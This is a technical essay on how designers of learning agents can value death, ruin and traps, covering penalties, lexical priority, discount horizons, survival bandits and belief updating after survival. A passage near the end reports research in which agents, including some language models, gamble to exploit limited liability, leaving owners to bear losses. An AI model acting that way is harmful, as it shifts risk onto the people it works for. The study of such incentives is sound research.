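Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their formula to random outcomes. An action is acceptable if the agent can keep its risk of ever failing below p, and an unacceptable action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The required penalty has qγ^H − p in its denominator, so it exists only if q is well above p. With γ = 0.9, H = 10 and rewards from 0 to 1, the penalty per step is about 5 for p = 1% and q = 50%, but about 2,150 for p = 1% and q = 3%. They add that q can never exceed p, which would make the condition impossible to meet. This is true if some action has a risk of exactly p, so the extension works only when there is a clear gap between acceptable and unacceptable actions.

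### A large loss and a wrong belief: the trap bandit

The agent's estimate of p may be wrong, and a loss that is large enough under one belief can be too small under another. Aryal and colleagues test this with a two-armed bandit, a game in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, or arms, with unknown payoffs. In each run, one arm, chosen at random, pays 1 point with probability 0.7, and the other pays 1 point with probability 0.3.

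Whether the world is safe or risky is also random. In a risky world, the better arm is a trap. It still gives 1 point with probability 0.7, but on some of the other pulls the agent loses 1,000 points instead of getting nothing.

The experiment compares three agents. The greedy Bayesian agent has a prior probability that the world is risky and always picks the arm with the higher expected reward. A second Bayesian agent uses Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acting as if it were true. The third agent assigns no probability to the world being risky and picks the arm with the best worst-case value. All three have the same beliefs about which arm gives a reward more often.

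The table gives the results, with regret in points.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
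| 1% | Worst-case | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the greedy agent with the right prior had a catastrophe rate of 4%, compared with 65% for the same agent with the wrong prior. The worst-case agent did as well as the Bayesian with the right prior, without needing a prior for this question. But when most worlds were safe, it avoided an arm that was nearly always harmless, so its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy agent.

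The regrets also show how dangerous the trap was. In a risky world, the other arm gives an average reward of 0.3, and the trap gives an average of 0.7 minus 1,000 times the chance of a catastrophe. Nearly all regrets in risky worlds are whole multiples of 9.6, the regret from one pull of the trap. For the arms' average rewards to differ by 9.6, the chance of a catastrophe must be 1% per pull. The highest regret, 960, corresponds to 100 pulls, which would have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. This fits the observed 65%.

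In a safe world, each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4 to regret. The worst-case agent's regret was 39.6, so in a typical run it chose the poorer arm 99 times out of 100.

With these numbers, a greedy agent that knows which arm gives a reward more often, and believes the world is risky with probability b, values a pull of that arm at 0.7 − 10b. The other arm is worth 0.3, so the agent prefers it when b is above 4%. A prior of 99% is far above this threshold and a prior of 1% is below it, so the agent with the wrong prior acted correctly given what it believed.

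A larger penalty could have changed the agent's choice. At a belief of 1%, it expects a catastrophe once in 10,000 pulls and gains 0.4 points per pull by taking the risk, so the loss would have to exceed 4,000 points to deter it. At a belief of 0.1%, the loss would have to exceed 40,000 points. To choose a sufficient penalty, a designer needs some idea of how small the agent's estimate of the danger might be.

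The higher penalty would also apply in safe worlds, where it would make the greedy agent behave much like the worst-case agent. At the original loss of 1,000 points, the cautious policy did worse there. The greedy agent lost an average of about 608 points per risky world, but risky worlds made up only 1% of the runs, so they added about 6 points to its average regret. The worst-case agent lost nearly 40 points in almost every run.

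The experiment models a very large loss, not death. The design does not end a run after a catastrophe, and a loss of 1,000 points proves that the world is risky, so the agent can then switch arms, which a dead agent could not do.

### Infinite penalties

A designer who doubts that any finite loss is large enough might make death infinitely bad. The break-even risk would then be zero, so the agent would never give up a perfectly safe option for a risky one.

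If death counts as an infinite loss, expected value can't rank options that all carry some risk of death. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a doctor choosing among three medications for a patient with a fatal disease. Each would cure the disease but could also kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously choose the third, but an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so all three have an expected value of minus infinity.

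AIXI would always be in the doctor's position, because it expects some measure loss after every action. If its designer made death infinitely bad, every action would be equally bad, and the agent would have no reason to avoid walking off a cliff.

### Strict priority for survival

The designer can avoid infinities by keeping survival and reward separate. The agent first compares its options by their probability of survival, and considers reward only if they tie. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because a dictionary likewise orders words by their first letter before their second. Computer scientists have applied this idea to Markov decision processes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives such objectives from axioms, with AI safety as one motivation. In its example, an agent choosing between two directions gives up a high reward in one if the other is safer, and takes the reward if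 both are equally safe.

This solves the doctor's problem, since the third medication gives the patient the best chance of survival. But it means the smallest difference in risk outweighs any amount of reward. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1.0000% risk of destruction if it stays in its garage and a 1.0001% risk if it goes out and makes all its deliveries. It stays in the garage because the risk there is slightly lower. In a realistic environment, two actions almost never have exactly the same risk, so the agent would hardly ever consider its reward. If it has to estimate the risks from data, random errors in the estimates would often decide what it does.

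A large enough finite penalty has the same effect. The penalty in *ROSARL* makes an agent choose the safest policy whatever the task's rewards are. Because it imitates strict priority, it has to grow without limit as the differences in risk shrink. On a real computer, rounding can make this imitation exact. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so if the expected penalty is around 10¹⁷, adding a reward of 1 doesn't change the stored value.

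Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every form of strict priority runs into trouble with risk. He considers three policies towards it:

- Zero tolerance means that the higher concern wins whenever there is any chance that it is at stake. Since almost everything has some probability, the higher concern takes over every decision.
- Maximal tolerance means that it wins only when it is certainly at stake. Almost nothing is certain, so the priority never has any effect.
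- A threshold means that it wins when the probability is above some limit, such as 1%. Two actions may then each be acceptable and yet be unacceptable together.

The threshold is the most natural choice for an engineer, but in practice what it permits depends on whether the designer applies it to single actions or to whole plans. If the limit is 1%, two actions with a 0.9% risk of death each are both permitted, but a plan that contains both is forbidden because its risk is about 1.8%. An agent that checks only single actions could take a hundred of these in a row, with a 60% chance of dying.

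*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with strict priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Its proposal gives values several dimensions, so that a life and a headache no longer share one scale, and lets the agent ignore sufficiently small risks. Whether a risk is small enough depends on both how abnormal the outcome would be and how probable it is. A designer who followed this proposal would need a measure of abnormality as well as a probability for each outcome.

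### The continuity axiom

The continuity axiom of expected utility theory rules out both infinite losses and strict priority. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. The axiom requires some probability, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with that probability and C otherwise. If C is death, B is the safe option and A is the outcome of a successful gamble, then the break-even risk is the probability of death at which the agent is indifferent. Any finite death value satisfies the axiom, because it makes the break-even risk small but never zero.

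Many people find the axiom hard to accept when C is terrible. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson describes someone with an excellent life who is offered a marginal improvement at some risk of death. Some people would refuse at any odds. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* discusses a similar case about income, in which no chance of an extra dollar seems worth any risk of losing everything. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* has a more frivolous example, in which someone who prefers green socks to red ones would have to give up some small chance of immortality to get the green ones under the axiom. According to the post, rationality doesn't require this.

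The usual reply is that people underestimate how small a probability can be. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* mentions a risk of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. People also accept much larger risks in ordinary life. As Stefánsson notes, someone who has dropped a £5 note might cross the street again to pick it up, although a car could kill them on the way. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because it shows that people take such risks but not that refusing them would be irrational.

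Stefánsson then asks whether a weaker axiom would be enough. Suppose someone ranks all outcomes from worst to best and accepts continuity only for neighbours in the ranking, where little is at stake. They would give up the second-best outcome for a gamble between the best and the third-best, if the chance of the best were high enough. Now suppose that whenever the gamble's bad result gets one place worse, a higher chance of the good result can make up for it. Repeating this step down the ranking leads the person to accept some risk of the worst outcome for the smallest possible improvement, which they wanted to refuse.

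Avoiding this conclusion requires stopping the steps somewhere, and Stefánsson suggests stopping them where outcomes become catastrophic. This works better for death than for money, because an agent in these models is either alive or dead, while income can fall one dollar at a time. It is harder to apply to traps, because a robot can lose its abilities gradually.

His final proposal allows an agent to risk catastrophe only for a large enough improvement. In an example with ten outcomes, where only the worst is catastrophic, the agent would accept some risk of catastrophe to move from the third-worst outcome to the best, but none to move from the second-best to the best. Such an agent would accept the risk of crossing a street to save its career, but not to pick up £5.

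These weaker axioms compare a certain outcome with a gamble, so they are of little use to an agent whose every option might kill it. That agent needs a way to weigh small differences in risk against differences in reward, and a finite death value provides one. The designer can set this value by choosing a risk of death that seems just barely acceptable for a given gain. If a one-in-a-million risk is just acceptable for raising the agent's value from 0.5 to 0.501, the formula gives d = 0.501 − 0.001/0.000001, or about −999.5.

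## Choosing the discount rate and the distance at which ruin counts

The penalties in *Safe Value Functions* had to grow with the time between a fatal mistake and the failure it caused, because the agent discounted the failure. A designer can also choose discount weights that make the agent look further ahead. The right weights depend on how soon death follows the mistake and whether the agent meets the danger once or repeatedly.

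### The effective horizon

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact definition of the effective horizon. For a small share ε, the horizon at step t is the smallest number of steps k for which

Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε

With geometric discounting the ratio is γᵏ, so the horizon is log ε/log γ, rounded up. For ε = 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, what happens after the horizon can change the agent's value by at most 0.01. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore assigns nearly the same value to dying after 44 steps as to living forever.

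*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses a share of one half, which gives 7, 69 and 693 steps for the same discount factors. Hutter points out that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking 5 moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

### A bonus now against the rest of a life

Suppose an agent earns a steady 0.5 per step. Once, it can take a bonus of 1 that arrives immediately but carries a probability p of death before the next step. If death has value 0, the agent stands to lose 0.5 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.5γ/(1 − γ). It accepts the bonus if p times this loss is less than 1, which means

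p < 2(1 − γ)/γ

| Discount factor | Discounted future at stake | Risks the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any, even certain death |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | below 22% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | below 2% |
| 0.999 | 499.5 | below 0.2% |

The discount factor affects the break-even risk by determining how much future reward the agent can lose. Lowering the death value would have the same effect as raising γ. If γ stays at 0.9 but the death state gives −55 per step, the agent stands to lose 55.5 × 9 = 499.5, so it again refuses risks above 0.2%.

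### A death that comes later

The value assigned to death does little to offset heavy discounting when death is far away. Suppose the agent can choose between 0.5 per step forever and 0.6 per step for n steps, followed by certain death, which is worth 0. Divided by the sum of the remaining discount weights, the first option is worth 0.5 and the second 0.6 × (1 − γⁿ). The agent chooses certain death if γⁿ is below 1/6, which happens when death is at least 18 steps away at γ = 0.9, 179 at γ = 0.99 and 1,791 at γ = 0.999.

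This agent knows when it will die and accepts that for an extra 0.1 points per step. It isn't gambling or mistaken about anything. It earns 10.8 points in its 18 steps, and an agent that took the safe option has more than that after 22 steps.

At γ = 0.9, a death reward of −55 deters the agent if death is at most 59 steps away, but at 60 steps the agent chooses death. Each further step of delay raises the penalty the designer needs by about 11%.

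Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculate how much an agent can lose by being too impatient. They compare an agent that uses a discount factor γ with one that uses a higher, correct factor γ*, and measure the loss using γ*. In the worst case, the impatient agent's choice is better by the maximum amount at every step up to some point, and worse by the maximum amount at every step after it. The steps before that point carry about half of the total discount weight under γ.

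For example, suppose one option gives a reward of 1 per step for 7 steps and then 0 forever, while another gives 0 for 7 steps and then 1 per step forever. An agent with γ = 0.9 chooses the first, because it values the first at 0.52 and the second at 0.48. A designer with γ* = 0.99 values the first at 0.07 and the second at 0.93. The largest possible loss for these two discount factors, by the designer's standard, is about 0.87 out of a possible 1.

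A designer may knowingly build an agent that is too impatient because, as Tětek and colleagues mention, optimising for the long term may take too much computation. The designer then needs another safeguard against slow deaths, such as a penalty at the point where the agent commits itself.

### Discounting as a chance of death

Discounting usually represents impatience, but it can also represent the risk of death. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, justify geometric discounting by supposing that the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. A reward k steps ahead then has weight γᵏ, the probability that the agent will live to collect it.

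A constant danger acts like extra discounting. If the agent has discount factor γ and dies with probability q at each step whatever it does, a reward k steps ahead has an expected weight of (γ(1 − q))ᵏ. If death has value 0, the agent ranks its options as if it lived in a safe world with discount factor γ(1 − q). For γ = 0.99 and q = 1%, this factor is 0.9801, which reduces the 1% horizon from 459 steps to 230. In the choice between 0.6 until death and 0.5 for life, the agent now accepts death if it is at least 90 steps away, instead of 179. An unavoidable danger reasonably makes the agent less careful about an avoidable one, because it has less expected future reward to lose.

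Putting the same danger in both the environment and the discount factor counts it twice. The choice between them also matters, because the agent can act to reduce a danger only if it is modeled in the environment. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance of breaking down after each step. Its expected discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50. An agent that never broke down would get the same total from about 0.5 per step, so if regular maintenance prevented all breakdowns, the agent would give up almost half its reward per step for it. But if the designer leaves breakdowns out of the environment and lowers the discount factor to 0.9801 instead, the agent won't give up any reward for maintenance, because maintenance no longer has any effect.

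Lattimore and Hutter describe an earlier proposal to leave out discounting and let the environment represent all risks of delay. They call this elegant because an environment can represent far more complicated preferences about time than a list of discount weights can. However, the value may not exist unless the reward still to come shrinks towards zero in every environment the agent might be in. The designer also loses a direct way to adjust how far ahead the agent looks.

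The designer may not know the rate of danger. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) mentions research that interprets discounting as uncertainty about such a rate. Suppose an agent thinks its chance of death per step is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. At first, it expects a 5.5% risk at the next step. Survival is much more likely at the lower rate, so after surviving 20 steps, the agent gives that rate a probability of 87%. It then expects a risk of only about 2.2%, so its horizon is longer even though its preferences haven't changed.

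### Risks that repeat

In the first example, the agent could take the bonus only once. If it can take the bonus at every step, at the same risk each time, it earns 1.5 per step for as long as it lives. Its discounted total is then 1.5/(1 − γ(1 − p)), compared with 0.5/(1 − γ) for never taking the bonus. Taking the bonus is better when p is below 2(1 − γ)/γ, the same threshold as for a single bonus.

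An agent that would accept a risk once accepts it every time. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of death per step, always taking the bonus is worth about 75 and never taking it is worth 50. The agent that always takes it has a 37% chance of being alive after 100 steps and a 1% chance after 459. Without discounting, the safe agent's total reward overtakes the risk-taking agent's expected total at step 283.

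Suppose a designer wants the agent to survive 1,000 steps with a probability of 99%. If the agent meets a tempting risk at every step, it must refuse any risk of death above about 0.001%. When the bonus for taking the risk is 1, refusing requires a discount factor γ of about 0.999995, which gives a 1% horizon of more than 900,000 steps. Since these deaths are immediate, the designer could instead keep γ at 0.99 and set the death reward to about −1,005 per step.

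### Plans that the agent will keep

A designer can let the agent's horizon change with age instead of fixing it for life, but some ways of doing so make the agent abandon its own plans. People can be inconsistent in the same way. Lattimore and Hutter note that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

In one example, an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at first, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. An agent that always considers only the present step and the next will decide at every step to wait for the higher reward, so it waits forever and receives nothing. An agent with geometric discounting does stop, for instance at the reward of 3/4 if γ is 0.9.

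Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which discounts avoid this. An agent may use one list of weights at step 1 and another at step k. Its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if the later list is a constant multiple of the earlier one from step k onwards. If the weights depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting meets this condition, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955. If they depend on the date, as in the formula for V, any list of weights gives consistent plans. Lattimore and Hutter also show that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, reduce the agent's expected discounted reward only slightly.

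The uncertain danger in the last example passes this test. The weight of each future step is the probability of surviving until then, and each time the agent survives a step, all the remaining weights rise by the same factor.

### Horizons that grow with age

One consistent choice gives step t the weight 1/(t(t + 1)). Since this equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), the weights from step t onwards sum to Γₜ = 1/t. Half of this remaining weight lies within the next t steps and 99% within the next 99t steps, so the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

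Hutter recommends such weights because they don't require the designer to fix a time scale in advance. He also finds them natural, since people aged k rarely seem to plan more than about k years ahead.

Under these weights, the agent becomes more cautious as it gets older. At age t, the bonus of 1 is worth 1/(t(t + 1)), and the steady 0.5 per step it would lose is worth 0.5/(t + 1) in total, so the agent accepts the bonus if p < 2/t. It accepts 0.6 per step until certain death only if death is more than 5t steps away, or 50 steps at age 10 and 5,000 at age 1,000.

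The table compares four kinds of weights. It gives the 1% horizon and the highest risk of death the agent accepts for the one-off bonus, at ages 100 and 10,000.

| Weight of step t | Horizon at 100 | Horizon at 10,000 | Risk at 100 | Risk at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵗ | 459 | 459 | 2% | 2% |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 113 | about 942 | about 10% | about 1% |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 9,900 | 990,000 | 2% | 0.02% |
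| 1 up to step 20,000, then 0 | 19,702 | 9,901 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The agent with a fixed lifetime becomes less cautious as it ages. With n steps left after the present one, it accepts any risk below 2/n. This threshold is 20% when ten steps remain, and on its last step the agent would accept certain death for any bonus.

The agent whose horizon grows has the opposite problem: it takes large risks while it is young. If it can take the bonus at a 1% risk at every step from age 1, it does so until age 200, when its threshold falls to 1%. By then, its chance of having survived is about 14%. A designer can avoid this by starting the age count higher. An agent that begins at t = 1,000 refuses risks above 0.2% from its first step, and its plans remain consistent.

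Growing caution doesn't guarantee survival, either. Suppose taking the bonus at age t carries a 1/t risk of death, which is always half the risk the agent would accept for a single bonus. Always taking the bonus has a value of 0.75 at every age, compared with 0.5 for never taking it. But an agent that always takes it from age 10 survives past age T with probability 9/T, which is 0.9% at age 1,000 and approaches zero as T grows.

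*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in its model of a universal agent. One of its options gives step k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs k. The resulting horizon grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

### Total and average reward without discounting

If the designer removes discounting and adds up the rewards, an endless life at 0.5 per step and one at 0.6 per step both have an infinite total, so the sum can't rank them. The sum works better when the agent is certain to die eventually. With a 0.1% chance of death after each step, earning 0.5 per step gives an expected total of 500. Earning 0.9 per step at a 0.2% risk gives an expected total of 450, so the agent prefers the safer life.

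The usual alternative to discounting is the average reward per step over an endless run. But this average cannot rank policies if every action carries at least a 0.1% risk of death, because every policy then has a long-run average of 0, just as it had an iterative value of 0.

When a perfectly safe life is available, an agent that maximizes average reward gives survival strict priority over any one-off gain. If it can earn 0.5 per step forever, a single gamble with probability p of death reduces its expected long-run average to 0.5 × (1 − p), and a one-off bonus of any size adds nothing to that average.

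The long-run average reward ignores any finite part of the agent's life. An agent that dies at step 10 has the same average as one that does well for ten million steps and then dies. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that an agent can follow an arbitrary policy for its first k steps and an optimal one afterwards without changing its average. This holds only if the arbitrary steps don't lead into a trap.

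In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a single reward grows the longer the agent waits. Hutter shows that with such a reward, an agent that maximises its average reward over an ever longer life also waits forever.

Hutter also asks when average and discounted reward agree. He compares the average reward over the first m steps, as m grows, with the discounted value of the rewards from step k on, as k grows. If both converge, their limits are equal for any discount weights that never increase. But one limit can exist without the other. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average approaches 1/2, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted value keeps switching between 0.53 and 0.47, depending on whether the next reward is 1 or 0. If the discount weights make the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age, either both limits exist or neither does, which is another reason he recommends such weights.

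The theorem is little help in valuing death. If an agent dies and receives 0 from then on, both limits are 0 regardless of when it died or what it earned before. Two measures can have the same limit and still rank today's choices differently.

### When an empty budget ends the run

So far, death has been a separate event with its own probability. In many real tasks, the rewards determine whether the agent continues. An investor who loses all their money has to stop investing, and a medical trial has to stop if the treatment does too much harm.

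Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, model ruin with a bandit whose arms pay between −1 and 1. The agent starts with a budget B and adds each reward to it. It has to stop if the budget falls to zero or below, and otherwise plays for T rounds. It doesn't know the arms' payoffs in advance.

If an arm pays only −1, 0 or 1, the risk of ruin has a simple formula. An agent with a whole-number budget that always pulls the same arm, with no time limit, is ruined with probability

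(P(−1)/P(+1))ᴮ

provided that the arm wins more often than it loses. If it doesn't, ruin is certain (unless the arm always pays 0).

The arm with the highest ratio of wins to losses is the safest, but it may not have the highest average payoff. Suppose arm A wins 10% of the time, loses 1% of the time and otherwise pays nothing, while arm B wins 60% of the time and loses 40%. A pays 0.09 per round on average and B pays 0.2. With a budget of 1, the risk of ruin is 10% for A and 67% for B. With a budget of 10, it is negligible for A and 1.7% for B.

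In a long game that starts with a budget of 1, always pulling A earns an expected 0.081 per round, because the agent survives 90% of the time. Always pulling B earns 0.067. An agent that pulls A until its budget reaches 20 and then switches to B earns about 0.18. As a general strategy, Riou and colleagues recommend securing survival until the risk of ruin has almost disappeared, then maximising reward.

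But the agent has to find out which arm is which, and every losing pull brings it closer to ruin. The early rounds are therefore the most dangerous, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem the agent can use them to experiment with little loss. Riou and colleagues prove that for every policy, there are some arms with which another policy does better by an amount that grows in proportion to T, as with the traps in Kosoy's example.

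They therefore look for policies that no other policy can beat in one case without doing worse in another. To keep the risk of ruin low in this sense, the agent can divide its budget among the arms and stop pulling an arm once it has lost that arm's share. It is then ruined only if it loses every arm's share. With a budget of 2 split evenly between A and B, the risk of ruin is 0.10 × 0.67, or about 7%. The risk would be 1% if the agent knew to use only A, and 44% if it used only B.

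This strategy may abandon a good arm after a few unlucky pulls. The paper's final algorithm fixes this by dividing the budget again each time it grows past a new threshold, so an agent with a larger budget can explore more. The algorithm's risk of ruin stays close to that of the cautious strategy. If it survives, its average reward approaches that of the best arm as the game gets longer.

Knowing T is also valuable. An agent loses at most 1 per round, so with 50 rounds left and a budget above 50 it can no longer be ruined and can ignore the danger. An agent that doesn't know how long the game will last has to stay careful until the end.

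All these policies maximise expected reward, so they avoid ruin only because it would reduce their rewards. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) instead includes a separate parameter, λ, that sets how strongly the agent avoids ruin. The designer can use it to make an agent more cautious without lengthening its horizon.

### When scarcity makes an agent gamble

An agent with a nearly empty budget isn't always careful. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that know the odds and stop when their budget runs out, but can't lose more than they have. If an agent with a budget of 10 suffers a loss of 100, it counts only 10 of that loss. This limited liability encourages it to gamble, although its wish to collect future rewards encourages caution.

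In the main example, an AI assistant tries to keep a person satisfied. The budget is the satisfaction built up so far, and the person ends the conversation if it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme, very detailed one.

| Action | Possible rewards | Average | Average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
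| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer has the highest true average. But with one exchange left and a budget of 10, both possible losses count as −10, so the assistant gives the extreme answer.

When the conversation has a long way to go and its satisfaction budget is low, the assistant asks for more detail instead of giving the extreme answer. The extreme answer still has an immediate advantage of 8 points, but it also carries a 5% chance of losing everything that would have followed, and this loss grows with the number of exchanges left. In the calculations, the assistant stops choosing the extreme answer as the horizon grows from 100 to 200 steps. Once its budget is above 20, a single moderate answer can't end the conversation, and the assistant eventually gives one.

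Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. When their budget is low, agents choose the safest action if the horizon is long enough and the action with the best upside if the end is close. If no series of losses could exhaust the budget in the time left, they choose the action with the highest average reward.

Another example is a choice between two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, while the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The golden coin is worth nothing on average, so an agent with plenty of money should never flip it. But an agent with $1 and three rounds to play can expect to finish with $6.88 if it flips the golden coin first, and $6.50 if it flips the silver coin first. With ten rounds, it can expect to finish with $10 if it starts with the golden coin and $11 if it starts with the silver coin.

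Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave this choice to five language models of the time. All five chose the silver coin for ten rounds. For three rounds, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3) chose the golden coin when allowed to reason as long as they needed, and the silver coin when instructed to reason little. The two models without a separate reasoning stage chose the silver coin. They present this as an illustration, not a statistical result, but it suggests that a model may begin to exploit limited liability once it can calculate well enough to detect it.

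Gambling of this kind is a problem if somebody else has to bear the rest of the loss. An automated trader may treat bankruptcy as the end of its task while its owner remains liable for the debts. Raising the penalty for the bad outcome doesn't help, because the agent's losses stop at its budget. If the worst reward in the assistant's example were −1,000 instead of −100, the extreme answer would still be worth 9.

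The paper suggests rewarding an alternative instead. In the last exchange, a bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral reaction would make the assistant ask for more detail, because the extreme answer never produces that reaction. A bonus for satisfaction would not make the assistant give the moderate answer, because the extreme answer satisfies the person slightly more often. The other remedy is a longer horizon, which gives the agent more to lose, although the model assumes a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities.

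A designer who can set the death value directly can instead make the penalty for ending the conversation equal to the part of the loss the assistant has not yet received, which is 10 points after a failed moderate answer and 90 after a failed extreme one. The two answers are then worth 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 7 and 9 − 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, their true averages, so the assistant gives the moderate answer. A fixed penalty would never lead it to the moderate answer, which ends the conversation twice as often as the extreme one. The assistant would give the extreme answer if the fixed penalty were below 160 points and ask for more detail if it were above 160.

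## Checking what the agent will believe about its death and what it will explore

The assistant in the budget example knows its odds exactly, but most agents have to estimate theirs. A death value affects a choice only in proportion to the probability the agent assigns to dying.

In the earlier gamble, success raises the agent's value from 0.5 to 0.6. With a death value of −999, the agent refuses the gamble if it believes the risk of death is above one in 9,996. If the true risk is one in ten but the agent believes it is one in 20,000, the agent takes the gamble, and the designer would have to lower the death value to about −1,999 to stop it. If the agent assigns death zero probability, it values the gamble at 0.6 whatever the death value is.

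An agent's estimate of the risk of death or a trap can be too low from the start, as in Aryal's trap bandit, where Bayesian agents with the wrong prior kept pulling the trapped arm. Its estimate of the risk of death can also fall as it keeps running, because it has only observed itself surviving.

### Survival as evidence of safety

Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if its measure loss is 0 after every history, and risky otherwise. Solomonoff normalisation, which rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, turns a risky environment μ into a safe one. For example, it turns the perilous environment into the harmless version, in which action 2 gives 2 points and never kills.

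By Theorem 9, if the true environment is computable and safe, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death at the next step approaches 0 with probability 1, whatever actions it takes. This is because AIXI's probabilities for the next percept converge to the true ones, which sum to 1, so the sum of AIXI's probabilities approaches 1 too.

Theorem 10 shows that if the agent's hypotheses include both a risky μ and its safe twin, the ratio of its belief in μ to its belief in the twin never rises. If μ has a measure loss of L at some step, each percept's probability in μ is 1 − L times its probability in the twin. Whichever percept arrives, Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of μ against the twin by 1 − L. Only the agent's death could be evidence for μ, and the agent doesn't update after it dies.

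An agent starts out 70% sure that it is in the perilous environment and 30% sure that it is in the harmless twin. Its belief in the perilous environment falls to 54% after it survives action 2 once and to 23% after it survives three times. The theorem applies only to this pair of hypotheses. Surviving 999 steps is no evidence against a third hypothesis in which the danger begins at step 1,000.

Smaller risks have the same effect more slowly. Suppose an agent initially gives equal probability to a world with no risk and one with a 1% risk of breaking down after each step. After n survived steps, its belief in the risky world is 0.99ⁿ/(1 + 0.99ⁿ). Suppose it also earns 1 per step, has a discount factor of 0.99, and can prevent all breakdowns by giving up part of its reward for maintenance.

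| Steps survived | Belief in the risky world | Expected risk at the next step | Most it would pay for maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 25% of its reward |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% | 13% |
| 200 | 12% | 0.12% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.007% | 0.3% |

If the agent is actually in the risky world, maintenance is worth almost half its reward at every age. But after 500 steps without maintenance, the agent will give up almost no reward for it, even though the death value and the danger are the same as before.

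A designer could make the agent more suspicious at the start, but it would need prior odds of about 152 to 1 in favour of the risky world to still be at even odds after 500 steps. AIXI's designer has little control over these odds, because the weights depend on program length and the twin's program needs only a fixed number of extra bits for the rescaling. If it needs 10, the risky world starts with an advantage of 1,024 to 1, and surviving a 1% risk at each step cancels that advantage in about 690 steps.

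### Whether the agent is making a mistake

Martin and colleagues find this result counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect, since AIXI experiences only the histories in which it stays alive. The survivors' beliefs are still accurate, so the designer has no bias to correct. Suppose a designer switches on 2,000 agents, half in the safe world and half in the risky one. After 100 steps, all 1,000 in the safe world are running, along with about 366 in the risky one. The risky world now contains 27% of the survivors, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. After 500 steps, it contains about 7 of the remaining 1,007.

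Philosophers have had a similar dispute about humanity. Nobody can find evidence that a past catastrophe ended all life on their own planet. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow" and argue that they make estimates of catastrophic risk based on the historical record too low. Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that what someone should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it is unimportant in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence.

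The case for a bias rests on analogies such as a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish with it learns little about how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas points out that the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with the pond, whereas being alive after many generations is much more likely if catastrophes are rare, so survival is evidence that they are rare.

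He makes the same point with a study of ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet, none of whom has had a fatal heart attack. This is good evidence about the diet if the researcher picked the ten at random when they were young, but it reveals almost nothing if the researcher went looking for centenarians. An agent reasoning about its own survival is like the researcher who picked people at random, while a designer who estimates the danger by examining only the robots that came back is like the one who went looking for centenarians.

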